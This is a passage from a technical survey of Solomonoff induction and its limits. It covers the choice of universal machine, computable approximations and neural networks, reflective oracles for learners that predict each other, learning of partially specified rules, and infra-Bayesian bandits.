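Incomputability is harder to deal with because the prior also depends on the choice of universal machine. On some machines, "ten 0s, then 1s forever" has a shorter program than "0 forever", so two universal priors can disagree about what follows ten 0s. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that two standard replies to critics are in tension.

The usual answer to the worry about the choice of machine is that differences between the priors' forecasts fade. Any two universal priors dominate each other, because their machines can run each other's programs. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962 then implies that their forecasts converge as the data accumulate, with probability one according to either prior. The forecasts never converge on some sequences, but both priors give these sequences a total probability of zero. The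 usual answer to the worry about computability is to use computable approximations.

The convergence argument doesn't carry over to the approximations, because the theorem requires them to dominate each other and they may not. By Putnam's argument, each approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another approximation may give that sequence a positive probability.

Suppose one learner uses Laplace's rule, and another puts half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on "alternate forever". If the data are 010101..., the mixed learner soon becomes almost certain that the alternation will never end, while the Laplace learner gives this probability zero at every stage. Their disagreement approaches the maximum possible, and the mixed learner gave this outcome a probability of one half at the start. Neth cites a general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that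 if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to this kind of polarisation.

We could demand that all acceptable approximations rule out the same things. Neth replies that they would then share an assumption stronger than computability, which the universal prior was supposed to avoid. A defender might instead claim to hold the uncomputable prior and use the approximation only to report it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold a prior that it can neither represent nor act on.

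The dilemma weakens the claim of universality more than it weakens any particular learner with cut-offs. If two approximations both keep the true hypothesis and give it positive weight, both converge to it, whichever machines they started from. But this is the ordinary guarantee under realizability, and it now requires an argument that both approximations kept the true hypothesis.

### Do neural networks inherit the ideal?

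Several researchers have suggested that neural networks in effect approximate Solomonoff's learner. In an early and direct test, *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict sequences drawn from a universal machine. The reasoning is that a forecaster minimises its expected log loss by matching the probabilities of the source. If the source is a universal machine running random programs, those are the probabilities of Solomonoff's prior, or of a bounded version when each program has limited time.

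According to Young, transformers, the networks behind today's language models, did better than all the other networks in the study, but they did worse on sequences longer than those in training. Young attributes this to the way the networks encoded positions in the sequence, citing later work by Tim Genewein and colleagues. This problem may be fixable, but Solomonoff's guarantee covers sequences of unlimited length. A trained transformer is still a computable forecaster, so Putnam's construction yields a sequence on which it fails in every round.

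As Sterkenburg describes their study, Chris Mingard and colleagues (2025) took an untrained, fully connected network that computes Boolean functions, which map a row of bits to a single bit, and chose its parameters at random. The probability of each function appearing acts as a prior over functions. This probability roughly followed $2^{-\tilde K}$, where $\tilde K$ is a measure of complexity based on the Lempel-Ziv compression algorithm. Simple functions were exponentially more likely than complex ones, and changing the distribution of the parameters made little difference. Mingard and colleagues use this bias toward simple functions to help explain why trained networks do well on new data, and they see a qualitative similarity to Solomonoff induction.

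The finding concerns simplicity as measured by Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a string by referring back to stretches that have already occurred. This works well on repetitive strings, but it compresses the digits of π about as poorly as random digits, even though a short program can produce them. The functions are also small. A Boolean function of seven bits is a table of only 128 outputs, and for objects this small the choice of universal machine can outweigh any difference in Kolmogorov complexity.

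Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, make the more ambitious claim that training a language model approximates the universal prior $M$. Any forecaster can be used to compress text, and the code is shorter when the forecaster gives higher probability to what comes next. For a given string $x$, they build a program from the model's weights, the compressed code for $x$, the number of decoding steps, and a random seed that determines how the text continues. Summing $2^{-\text{length}}$ over the programs for all seeds gives a quantity $\overline{M}(x)$ that is at most $M(x)$, since it counts only some of the programs that print $x$. As training lowers the model's loss, the code gets shorter and $\overline{M}(x)$ rises towards $M(x)$. They also argue that, for long contexts, the model's next-token probabilities match those of $\overline{M}$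 after rescaling.

The inequality is correct, but little about it is specific to language models. Laplace's rule can also compress data, and the same argument would work with it in the model's place. A rising lower bound doesn't show that the remaining gap is small. Wan and Mei treat the trained weights as part of the universal machine, so the weights add nothing to the length of the program. If the machine were chosen before training, the program would have to include the weights or a shorter description of them. For a model with three billion parameters at 16 bits each, the weights take up 48 billion bits.

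Wan and Mei tested a practical consequence of the theory on four language models with three to eight billion parameters. They put ten worked examples in the prompt and measured how well the model classified new texts. They compared hard examples, to whose correct labels the model gave the lowest probability, with easy ones, to whose correct labels it gave the highest. The hard examples gave higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, but the gains varied widely. For one of the smaller models, accuracy at spotting spam rose from 76.6 per cent with easy examples to 90.1 per cent with hard ones, while for a larger model on an emotion task it rose only from 57.6 to 57.7 per cent. The result is useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory, because almost any account of learning predicts that a model will learn little from an example it already gets right.

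Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, ask instead what Solomonoff's prior contains. A Bayesian using a statistical model with adjustable parameters, such as a coin with an unknown bias, averages the probability of the data over all parameter values. The result, called the evidence, $Z_n$, is an integral over a continuous range, whereas Solomonoff's prior is a sum over separate programs.

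To connect the two, Troiani and Murfet construct one machine that turns random bits into simulated data. It picks a region of the parameter space at random, generates an observation using the centre of the region, then moves to a smaller region inside it, and so on. The regions shrink fast enough that the error in the log probability of observation $t$ is at most $1/t^2$. These errors add up to at most $\pi^2/6$, so the machine's probability for any data is within a factor of about 5.2 of the evidence. By dominance,

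$$-\log M(x) \le -\log Z_n + \text{constant}$$

The constant depends on the model but not on the data or how much data there is. The proof requires the model to be computable and its probabilities to stay above some positive minimum.

A theorem by Sumio Watanabe gives the size of the evidence when the observations are independent draws from one source and some further conditions hold. After $n$ observations, the log loss exceeds that of the best parameter setting by about $\lambda \log n$, where $\lambda$ is the model's learning coefficient. In well-behaved models, $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. A coin has one parameter, so $\lambda$ is 1/2, which matches the $\frac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits that Laplace's rule loses because the bias is unknown. In models such as neural networks, where many parameter settings can give the same function, $\lambda$ can be smaller.

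So Solomonoff's learner does at most a constant worse than a Bayesian average over the parameters of any such model, which could be a neural network. This bound doesn't imply that the network does nearly as well as Solomonoff's learner, or that ordinary training comes close to the Bayesian average.

Sterkenburg has a general objection to describing networks, or machine learning as a whole, as approximations to Solomonoff's ideal. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine and choose cut-offs so that the machine runs only that method within those limits. The method then counts as an approximation to that machine's universal prior. Even the learner whose only hypotheses were the biases 1/3 and 2/3 counts as one, so we can't infer from this how well a method will predict. Wan and Mei's proof similarly builds the trained weights into the machine.

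The objection has less force when researchers fix the universal machine in advance, as Grau-Moya and colleagues did. They could compare their networks with a definite target, which the networks could have failed to match. But the choice of machine still favours some patterns over others, and the convergence theorems don't justify choosing one universal machine over another or show which approximation will do best on limited data. Sterkenburg advises treating a network's bias towards simplicity like any other restrictive assumption and finding out which kinds of data it suits.

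## Is the real world, with the learner inside it, in the class?

Solomonoff's prior guarantees realizability only if some program could have produced the data, or at least the probabilities they were drawn from. The real world would fail this condition if nature were not computable. It might also fail because it contains the learner, whose forecasts no program can compute.

### Is nature computable?

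According to the physical Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a physical system can. The older Church-Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following fixed rules. The evidence for the older thesis is strong, but *Quantum Information Theory and the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics* points out that this evidence is not about what physical systems can do.

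*Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) describes the physical thesis as unproven but the default hypothesis in computer science and physics. The thesis is an empirical claim, since its truth depends on the laws of physics. One argument for it, given in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024), is that quantum mechanics seems to underlie everything, and a quantum computer can simulate any quantum system. An ordinary computer can in turn simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps very slowly. This slowness doesn't affect the thesis, but it matters for a learner that excludes slow programs.

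Randomness in nature is compatible with computable laws. *Is Turing's Thesis the Consequence of a More General Physical Principle?* (2012) gives a computable model of a noisy detector under which every sequence of readings is possible, including sequences that no program could print. Solomonoff's learner needs only the probabilities to be computable, as they are for a fair coin.

Still, Mark Schervish's quip that nature may not be subject to statisticians' computability restrictions is a fair reply to anyone who takes the thesis for granted. Those restrictions apply to statisticians because they have to calculate their forecasts, but a planet can follow its orbit without calculating anything. Data can't settle the matter either, because for any finite record there is a program that prints it.

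If the thesis is false, the learner may still predict well. Suppose a light gives a long flash in round $n$ if the $n$th program eventually stops, and a short flash otherwise. No program can compute this sequence, so the physical thesis implies that no such light exists. But a program can print the first million flashes if it is given the number of long ones, which takes 20 bits. It runs the first million programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never will. The learner's total log loss over the million flashes is therefore at most 20 bits plus the length of some fixed instructions, compared with a million bits for always forecasting one half.

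Uncomputable physics would weaken the optimality guarantee, though, because the guarantee covers only computable rivals. If such a light existed, people could build it into a forecasting device that the guarantee doesn't cover.

### A world that contains the learner

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that Solomonoff's prior belongs to its own hypothesis class. But the prior's forecasts are harder to compute than the prior itself, so a world in which something acts on those forecasts may fall outside the class. AIXI's choices, for example, are outside it, so an AIXI agent may give no weight to a world that contains a second AIXI agent.

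Having the agent predict its own actions does not fix this by itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one sequence drawn from the universal prior. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the paper shows that the agent's own behaviour lies outside its hypothesis class and that the agent fails to learn from certain adversarial, uncomputable sequences.

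Computable learners have a similar problem. A program for the whole world has to include the learner's program along with everything else. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment. Two learners that have to predict each other can't each be more powerful than the other.

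### Two learners who predict each other

In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who play the same game repeatedly. Each player has a prior over the other's strategies and always chooses the best action given their current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each prior gives positive probability to the strategy the other player actually uses, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own strategy. The condition on the priors, which they called a grain of truth, is realizability for a world that contains other learners.

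A class has to contain the best responses to beliefs about that same class. Leike and colleagues give a small example of a class that does, using the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, defecting gives a player a higher score than cooperating, whatever the other player does, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. For each round $n$, the class contains a strategy that cooperates until round $n$ or until the opponent defects, and then defects forever. It also contains the strategy that never defects first. A player who believes that the opponent is using one of these strategies will want to cooperate until just before the expected defection and then defect forever, and that plan is already in the class.

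This no longer holds if the class also includes "tit for tat", which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. A player might now defect because it expects the opponent to defect soon, then cooperate again in case the opponent is playing tit for tat and will cooperate in return. The class doesn't contain this plan, because the original strategies never return to cooperation and tit for tat never defects first.

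If we add a missing strategy to one learner's class, another strategy may then be missing from the other's. Suppose Bob's class lacks Ann's best strategy, so we add it. Bob's beliefs change, and his best strategy may change to one that Ann's class lacks. Adding that one to her class may change her best strategy too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* identifies this loop as the core of the problem. The solution has to be a class that already contains the best strategies of learners who use it.

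More computing power doesn't remove the loop, just as it doesn't answer Putnam's argument. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that a machine that can tell which ordinary programs halt still can't, in general, predict another machine with the same power. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that a similar gap remains for machines with any added device whose answers are fixed.

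### What a reflective oracle does

Fallenstein and colleagues use the game Matching Pennies to illustrate the difficulty. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that can read each other's code. If each runs the other's code to see what it will choose, neither run ever finishes. No other method would let both predict correctly either, because whichever player was about to lose would switch. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose at random, with equal probability of heads and tails.

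A reflective oracle is an idealised device that builds this kind of randomness into its answers. Given a program and a number $p$, it must answer yes if the program outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$, and no if the probability is smaller. The program may itself consult the oracle. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random, with whatever odds make its answers consistent.

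This helps, for example, with a program that queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 0.3, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Either fixed answer would be wrong, because the program would never output 1 if the oracle always answered yes, and would always output 1 if the oracle always answered no. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 0.3, and at that threshold the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

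Fallenstein and colleagues proved that one set of answer probabilities can satisfy all such conditions. Leike and colleagues then showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their procedure assigns rough answer probabilities to the first $k$ queries, runs the programs for $k$ steps, and checks for contradictions. It then adds another query and increases the precision, backtracking whenever no consistent extension exists. Each stage has only finitely many possible rough assignments, so the one chosen at that stage eventually stops changing. But nobody can tell when that has happened, and no reflective oracle is computable.

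### Why the class contains its own universal predictor

Let the hypothesis class consist of the forecasts of all programs that may consult one fixed reflective oracle. Some of these programs never produce an output. The oracle assigns their missing probability to 0 or 1, so every program gets a complete forecast. We can then build a universal predictor:

1. List all the programs and give each a positive weight.
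2. Find each program's forecast by asking the oracle whether the probability of a 1 is greater than 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on. Ten questions narrow it down to an interval about 0.001 wide. This never requires running the program, so it can't get stuck.
3. Average the forecasts, giving more weight to programs with better records.

The instructions for computing the average are themselves a program that consults the oracle, so the average belongs to the class. However, Solomonoff's weights can only be approximated from below. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a program that queries the oracle about the program's own forecasts. The result belongs to the class and dominates every other member. Kusum uses the same property to study patterns that cover only part of the data.

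Putnam's argument no longer produces a sequence that defeats the predictor. We can still write a program that uses the oracle to check whether the predictor's probability for a 1 is above one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. But this program is now in the class. Whenever the forecast is not exactly one half, the predictor loses more than one bit and the program's own forecast loses nothing. By dominance, if the program is 200 bits long, the predictor takes such a loss at most 200 times on average, apart from the usual constant. In every other round the forecast is exactly one half, so the oracle may answer at random, and the program's output is then random too.

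The oracle can also choose actions. Suppose action A is worth 0.7 and action B is worth 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Leike and colleagues use a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{0.7-0.4+1}{2}=0.65$$

and ask the oracle whether this is greater than one half. A yes means A and a no means B. If the actions are worth the same, the probability is exactly one half and the oracle may choose at random, which costs nothing. So the best strategy for a learner with this class is also available to programs that consult the oracle, and a world containing several such learners stays in the class.

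### What the players learn

Fallenstein and colleagues show that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium in single-round games. In 2016, Leike and colleagues claimed convergence in repeated games for Bayesian players who know the game. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2016 paper, say that it did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem. They supply the missing construction and prove that Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class eventually play much as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium of a computable repeated game.

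Several earlier theorems had suggested that no large class could have a grain of truth. John Nachbar's assumes that every random strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart that only chooses actions the random one plays with at least some minimum probability. Wyeth and colleagues construct a random strategy in their class for which this fails. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that learning fails if we change the payoffs by small random amounts, because two actions are then almost never worth exactly the same and rational players stop randomising. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, which rules out changes by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can influence the values enough to make them exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but it also shows that their result depends heavily on exact ties.

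A grain of truth doesn't guarantee that players will reach equilibrium if they don't know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two players in Matching Pennies with dogmatic priors. One repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, and the other always plays heads. The first player wins two rounds in three. The second could win every round by playing the opposite of the first player's pattern, but it never tries because it expects any deviation from heads to leave it with nothing forever after. Thompson sampling explores enough to avoid this, and players who use it converge to approximate equilibrium in any computable game, even if they don't initially know that other players exist. These strategies can be limit-computable.

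All the players have to use the same oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues show that, for any Nash equilibrium of a single-round game, some reflective oracle leads the players to it. If two drivers have to choose a side of the road, one oracle would have both drive on the left and another would have both drive on the right, so drivers with different oracles could collide. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for people in general, but suggest, more speculatively, that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for parts of a single mind.

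### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the approach to agents whose hypotheses describe the agent and its surroundings together. These agents predict their own actions as well as their observations, so an action can be evidence about the rest of the world. If two identical copies of such an agent play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can treat its own choice to cooperate as evidence that the other will cooperate, and may therefore cooperate even though defecting is the standard game-theoretic choice. Decision theorists have long disputed whether such evidence should guide a choice, and the convergence theorems do not settle the question.

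The paper proves that worlds containing these agents stay in the class if everything in them can run with the same reflective oracle. It also introduces another oracle, which directly answers queries about the universal predictor's forecasts. With this oracle, programs that never produce an output add nothing to the forecasts, as in Solomonoff's original method. One disadvantage is that all agents must share one prior. Another is that, for each bit of output, a program must fix a limit on its number of queries before making any. The agents can therefore plan only a finite number of steps ahead, using approximate values.

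If the agents plan further ahead and more precisely over time, their actions approach the best responses to their own beliefs. For any fixed planning depth, however, the paper constructs a universal machine and a computable environment for which the agent never settles on the best response, even though its class contains the truth. Dogmatic beliefs may also be harder to escape for an agent that predicts itself, because it can take merely deviating from its usual behaviour as evidence that it lives in a bad world.

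### How much this restores

Reflective oracles show that a learner can belong to its own hypothesis class without contradiction. Realizability holds for every world built from programs that can call the learner's oracle. This includes every ordinary computable world, because a program need not use the oracle. Within this class, the prediction guarantees hold even when the world contains other learners of equal power.

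But no computer can run the learner. If the physical Church-Turing thesis is true, nothing in nature can serve as its oracle either, so the learner could not exist in the kind of world that the original prior was meant to cover. A program could use an approximation to the oracle, but Putnam's construction would again apply to its forecasts. For a learner that people could build, in a world with others like it, we would still need a separate argument that its class contains that world.

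## Can it learn a concept when the rest of the data follow no program?

A concept learner must predict only part of the data. The mushroom learner, for example, must predict the labels but not the photographs. Suppose a 500-bit program can compute each label from the gills in the photograph. The photographs may follow no program, especially if an opponent picks each one after seeing the learner's forecasts. The intended concept is then computable, but the stream of photographs and labels is outside the hypothesis class.

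The usual bound is weak even when the photographs come from a computable source, because it depends on the complexity of the inputs and the classifier together. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) make this point in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, using the example of telling black-and-white films from colour ones. This should be easy to learn, although any realistic distribution over films is very complex. If the mushroom photographs take ten million bits to describe, the limit on the total squared error rises from about 170 to about 3.5 million.

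The simplest version of the problem is a sequence such as 00 11 00 00 11, in which each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) says that any child would soon spot the pattern, but that nobody knew whether Solomonoff's method would learn it.

Dominance doesn't guarantee that the learner will predict the even bits well. The class includes the hypothesis that each odd bit is a fair coin flip and each even bit repeats the one before it. This hypothesis loses one bit per pair, so after 1,000 pairs the learner has lost at most 1,000 bits plus a constant. But if the learner lost only 700 bits on the odd positions, the bound would still allow it to lose 300 on the even ones.

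### Choosing the odd bits against the learner

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, showed that the ordinary learner can fail on this pattern. Their construction exploits programs that stop producing output. The first step is to find a string after which the learner is almost certain that the data have ended:

1. Start with an empty string, and approximate the prior $M$ from below by running all programs in parallel.
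2. When the running total for the string followed by some bit exceeds $2^{-1000}$, write the opposite bit.
3. Repeat from the new string.

Each new bit excludes more than $2^{-1000}$ of the prior's weight. The total weight is at most one, so the string stops growing after at most $2^{1000}$ steps. At that point neither continuation has weight above $2^{-1000}$, so together they have at most $2^{-999}$.

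The string itself has far more weight, because a short program can follow this recipe and print each bit as it finds it. If the program is 200 bits long, the string has weight at least $2^{-200}$. The learner therefore assigns a combined probability of at most $2^{-799}$ to the two possible next bits, and the rest to the possibility that no more bits will come. The program never signals that the string is complete, because it keeps checking whether to print another bit.

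Lattimore and colleagues join infinitely many such blocks, with thresholds that shrink fast enough to outweigh the effect of the earlier blocks. Then they write every bit twice. Adding a fixed number of bits to a program that prints the original string and stops turns it into one that prints the doubled string and stops just before the last repetition. So at infinitely many even positions, the learner gives at least a fixed share of its probability to the data ending there. Its probability for the correct bit therefore does not converge to 1, even though every even bit repeats the bit before it.

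In this failure, the missing probability goes to the possibility that the data end, and hardly any goes to the wrong bit, so picking the likelier bit eventually always gives the right answer. Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that the failure occurs for some versions of the universal prior but not all.

### What normalising repairs

Lattimore and colleagues proved that normalising the learner's forecasts, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 add up to one, solves this problem. The normalised learner's probability for the correct bit converges to 1 on the bits that a computable rule determines, whatever the other bits are. The rule must always either predict the next bit or abstain.

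The proof concerns the programs that predict the wrong bit. A computer can compare a program's output with the rule and cut it off at the first violation, which leaves a program that prints one finite string and marks its end. Such programs have little weight because they have to encode where to stop. For example, "print 0 forever" contributes the same weight to a run of $n$ zeros however large $n$ is, but the programs that print exactly $n$ zeros and mark the end have a total weight of only about $2^{-K(n)}$, which tends to zero. A general theorem states that the same happens along every infinite sequence, so the wrong bit's share vanishes. The argument doesn't cover programs that stop without breaking the rule, but normalising removes them from the comparison.

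The general theorem was a private communication from four mathematicians, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof. Their paper proves the same convergence by a different method and adds rates. For a rule with a $k$-bit program, the squared errors on the bits the rule determines add up to at most a constant times $k^4\,2^{2k}$. This is finite, so the errors tend to zero, but lengthening the program by ten bits multiplies the bound by more than a million. Solomonoff's bound depends only on the logarithm of the true hypothesis's weight, but this proof divides by the weight itself, which makes the bound exponential in $k$.

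If the classifier runs within a computable time limit fixed beforehand, the bound for classification is much better, at a constant times $k^3 \log^4 k$. Increasing $k$ from 100 to 110 bits then raises the bound by less than half. The improvement comes from the halving algorithm, an old method in learning theory that predicts by majority vote among the remaining candidate classifiers. Starting with $2^k$ candidates, the majority can be wrong at most $k$ times, because each mistake eliminates at least half of those remaining.

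Lattimore and colleagues had hoped that the errors, without squaring, would total at most a constant multiple of the rule's complexity. Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that this is false. Even if the correct label is always 0, someone can choose the inputs so that the total error grows without limit, though very slowly, almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of inputs.

A different prior, "online" algorithmic probability, avoids the problem. Its programs receive the inputs and predict only the labels, much as AIXI's environment programs receive its actions. Dominance then applies to the labels alone, and the total error stays below a constant. This prior may be the better choice for the mushroom teacher, who knows which part of the data is the label. It is less useful to a learner that has to discover which parts of its data are predictable.

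### Incomplete models

*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) treats a partial rule as a hypothesis in its own right. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions over infinite sequences, meaning that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. The repeated-bit rule is the set of all distributions in which every even-numbered bit equals the one before it. The paper also gives an example with three possible observations, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that replaces the true reading with a random one three times in ten.

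Realizability now requires only that the true distribution be in one of the sets. An opponent may choose which distribution in that set is true, and may react to the forecasts. One distribution can also satisfy several incomplete models, such as one rule for the labels and another for the brightness of the photographs.

Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, under some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge with probability one to every true model on the list. The proof imagines gamblers betting against the forecaster's probabilities. If a bit is certain to repeat the one before it, but the forecaster gives this a probability of only 0.8, a gambler can pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bit repeats, and make 20 cents every time. The forecaster sets its probabilities so that the gamblers as a group never make a net profit,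 which limits how much each of them can win. If the forecasts didn't converge to a true model, the gamblers betting on that model would win without limit.

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy doesn't address how much computation the forecaster takes. The forecaster is also a special construction, so the theorem doesn't imply that a universal prior would do the same.

### Kusum's theorem

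Kusum proves such a result for the universal predictor with a reflective oracle. The incomplete models here are rules that, after any history, give a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for the probability that the next bit is 1. Where the rule fixes the next bit, the two limits are equal. Where it leaves the bit open, they are 0 and 1. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predictor's forecast in round $t$ and the permitted interval, which is zero if the forecast is inside. If the limits are computable, then for every distribution that respects them,

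$$\text{expected value of }\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} d_t^2 \;\le\; \frac{(K(l,u)+C)\ln 2}{2}$$

where $K(l,u)$ is the length of the shortest program for the two limits and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on the rule. This has the same form as Solomonoff's squared-error bound, but it depends only on the complexity of the rule. The complexity of the photographs no longer matters.

The proof builds a comparison hypothesis out of the rule and the predictor:

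1. Where the predictor's forecast is inside the permitted interval, the comparison hypothesis copies it. Where the forecast is outside, the comparison hypothesis uses the nearest end of the interval.
2. A program can do this by asking the oracle for the predictor's forecasts, so the comparison hypothesis belongs to the predictor's own class. It needs only the code for the rule and some fixed instructions.
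3. By dominance, the predictor's total log loss exceeds that of the comparison hypothesis by at most $K(l,u)+C$ bits.
4. The two make the same forecast wherever the rule leaves the bit open, so those rounds cancel. In the others, Pinsker's inequality shows that the predictor's expected extra loss is at least $2d_t^2$ in natural units.

The third and fourth steps close the gap that dominance left in the repeated-bit problem. The earlier argument compared the predictor with a hypothesis that flipped a coin for the odd bits, so the predictor could offset losses on the even bits by doing better than the coin on the odd ones. The new comparison hypothesis does exactly as well as the predictor on the odd bits, so the predictor has no gains there to offset its losses on the even ones.

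For the repeated bits, suppose $K(l,u)+C$ is 50 bits. Each time the predictor assigns probability 0.9 to the correct even bit, it loses 0.152 bits and the comparison hypothesis loses nothing, so this can happen at most 328 times. The sum of the plain errors on these bits is also finite. Bauwens and Kuznetsov showed that the ordinary predictor cannot guarantee this.

The theorem covers rules that involve chance, such as a teacher who mislabels one photograph in ten at random. If the rule and the constant total 100 bits, the expected number of label forecasts that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,500, no matter who chooses the photographs. Kusum extends the result to events that depend on the next $m$ bits, with a bound roughly $m$ times as large.

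Another result in the paper holds for any source. If the predictor's probability for a 1 keeps falling between 0.6 and 0.7, the proportion of 1s in those rounds eventually comes arbitrarily close to that range, provided that forecasts near its edges count for less. The learner whose only hypotheses were the biases 1/3 and 2/3 fails this test on a fair coin, because it often gives heads a probability of nearly 2/3, and heads come up in only about half of those rounds.

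The second step of the proof doesn't work for Solomonoff's ordinary predictor, because its forecasts are only limit-computable and a hypothesis that copies them need not belong to the predictor's class. Lattimore and colleagues asked whether the normalised predictor also learns patterns involving chance, and Kusum says the new theorem does not answer this. Bauwens and Kuznetsov don't know whether the exponential bound for general patterns can be made polynomial.

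It is also unknown whether the normalised predictor always learns rules that never report that they are abstaining. For example, the imaginary light gives a long flash in round $n$ if the $n$th program eventually stops, and a short flash otherwise. A program can forecast the long flashes by running the $n$th program and waiting for it to stop, but before a short flash it waits forever without reporting that it is abstaining. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the normalised predictor can fail to learn such rules.

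### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism extends incomplete models from prediction to action. Kosoy developed it with Alexander Appel and described it in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP as a framework for learners whose hypotheses all fail to describe the real world. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the learner judges an action by its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set.

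The clearest guarantees are for what Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, call robust bandits. In every round the learner picks an option, an opponent picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that option, and the learner sees the outcome. Let $V^*$ be the highest expected reward per round that someone who knew the true hypothesis could be sure of. The learner's regret over $T$ rounds is

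$$R_T = T\,V^* - \text{expected total reward}$$

Suppose lever A gives an average reward of 0.5, and the opponent can set lever B's average anywhere from 0.4 to 1. Only A guarantees an average of 0.5, so $V^*$ is 0.5 and a learner that always pulls A has no regret. This holds however the opponent reacts, and the learner needs no model of the opponent. But if the opponent sets B's average at 0.9 in every round, the learner gets 0.4 less per round on average than it would from B, and still has no regret because regret is measured against $V^*$.

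Infra-Bayesianism drops the requirement that some hypothesis describe the world completely, but at least one of its hypotheses, which are sets of distributions, must still contain the true distribution. The set of all distributions always does, but its worst case is the worst possible outcome whatever the learner does, so adding it to the class guarantees nothing useful. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on which true regularities the class can express.

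The usual alternative, agnostic learning, makes no assumption about the environment and requires the learner to do nearly as well as the best of a given set of strategies. Solomonoff's optimality guarantee for prediction is agnostic in this sense. For learners that act, Kosoy and Pathak note that agnostic guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data, so they study a weaker target.

The learning theory is recent and covers fairly simple settings. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) proves regret bounds for classes in which linear equations connect the chosen option to the possible average outcomes. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) improves these bounds and covers reinforcement learning with a limited number of states, but does not address computing time. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) studies classification with hypotheses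 that allow several labels for the same input. The learner may also name several labels, and makes a mistake if none of them is correct or if the true hypothesis rules any of them out. The best achievable number of mistakes in $N$ rounds is constant, proportional to $\sqrt N$, or proportional to $N$, depending on the class and up to logarithmic factors.

Kosoy and Pathak gave a polynomial-time learner for a linear case. It keeps a record of the combinations of option and average outcome that the opponent has produced so far, and favours the option with the best worst case according to this record. When the outcomes depart too far from the record, the learner enlarges it, which it needs to do only about $\log T$ times in $T$ rounds. The regret grows roughly as $\sqrt T$, which is the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. Kosoy and Pathak had reached $T^{2/3}$, and OpenAI's model GPT-6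 Astra improved this to $\sqrt T$. Over a million rounds, that reduces the main factor in the bound from 10,000 to 1,000.

In this efficient case, the options and the outcomes must each form a ball in ordinary space. If the outcomes form a simplex (the generalisation of a triangle) or the options form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), the problem becomes NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method probably doesn't exist. In these cases, finding the best option is hard even when the true hypothesis is known. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a class where finding the best option is easy but learning is still computationally hard.

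## How much data does so large a class demand?

When the data come from a hypothesis $m$, the squared errors of Solomonoff's learner have an expected total of at most $K(m)\ln 2/2$. A forecast that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to this total, so the expected number of such forecasts is at most

$$\frac{K(m)\ln 2}{2\times 0.01}\approx 34.7\,K(m)$$

If $m$ is deterministic, counting the log loss directly gives a tighter bound. Each time the learner gives the correct bit a probability of 0.9 or less, it loses at least 0.152 bits. Its total loss is at most $K(m)$ bits, so this can happen at most $6.6\,K(m)$ times.

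| $K(m)$ in bits | Forecasts off by more than 0.1, any source | Forecasts off by more than 0.1, deterministic source | Wrong bit given the higher probability, deterministic source |
|---|---|---|---|
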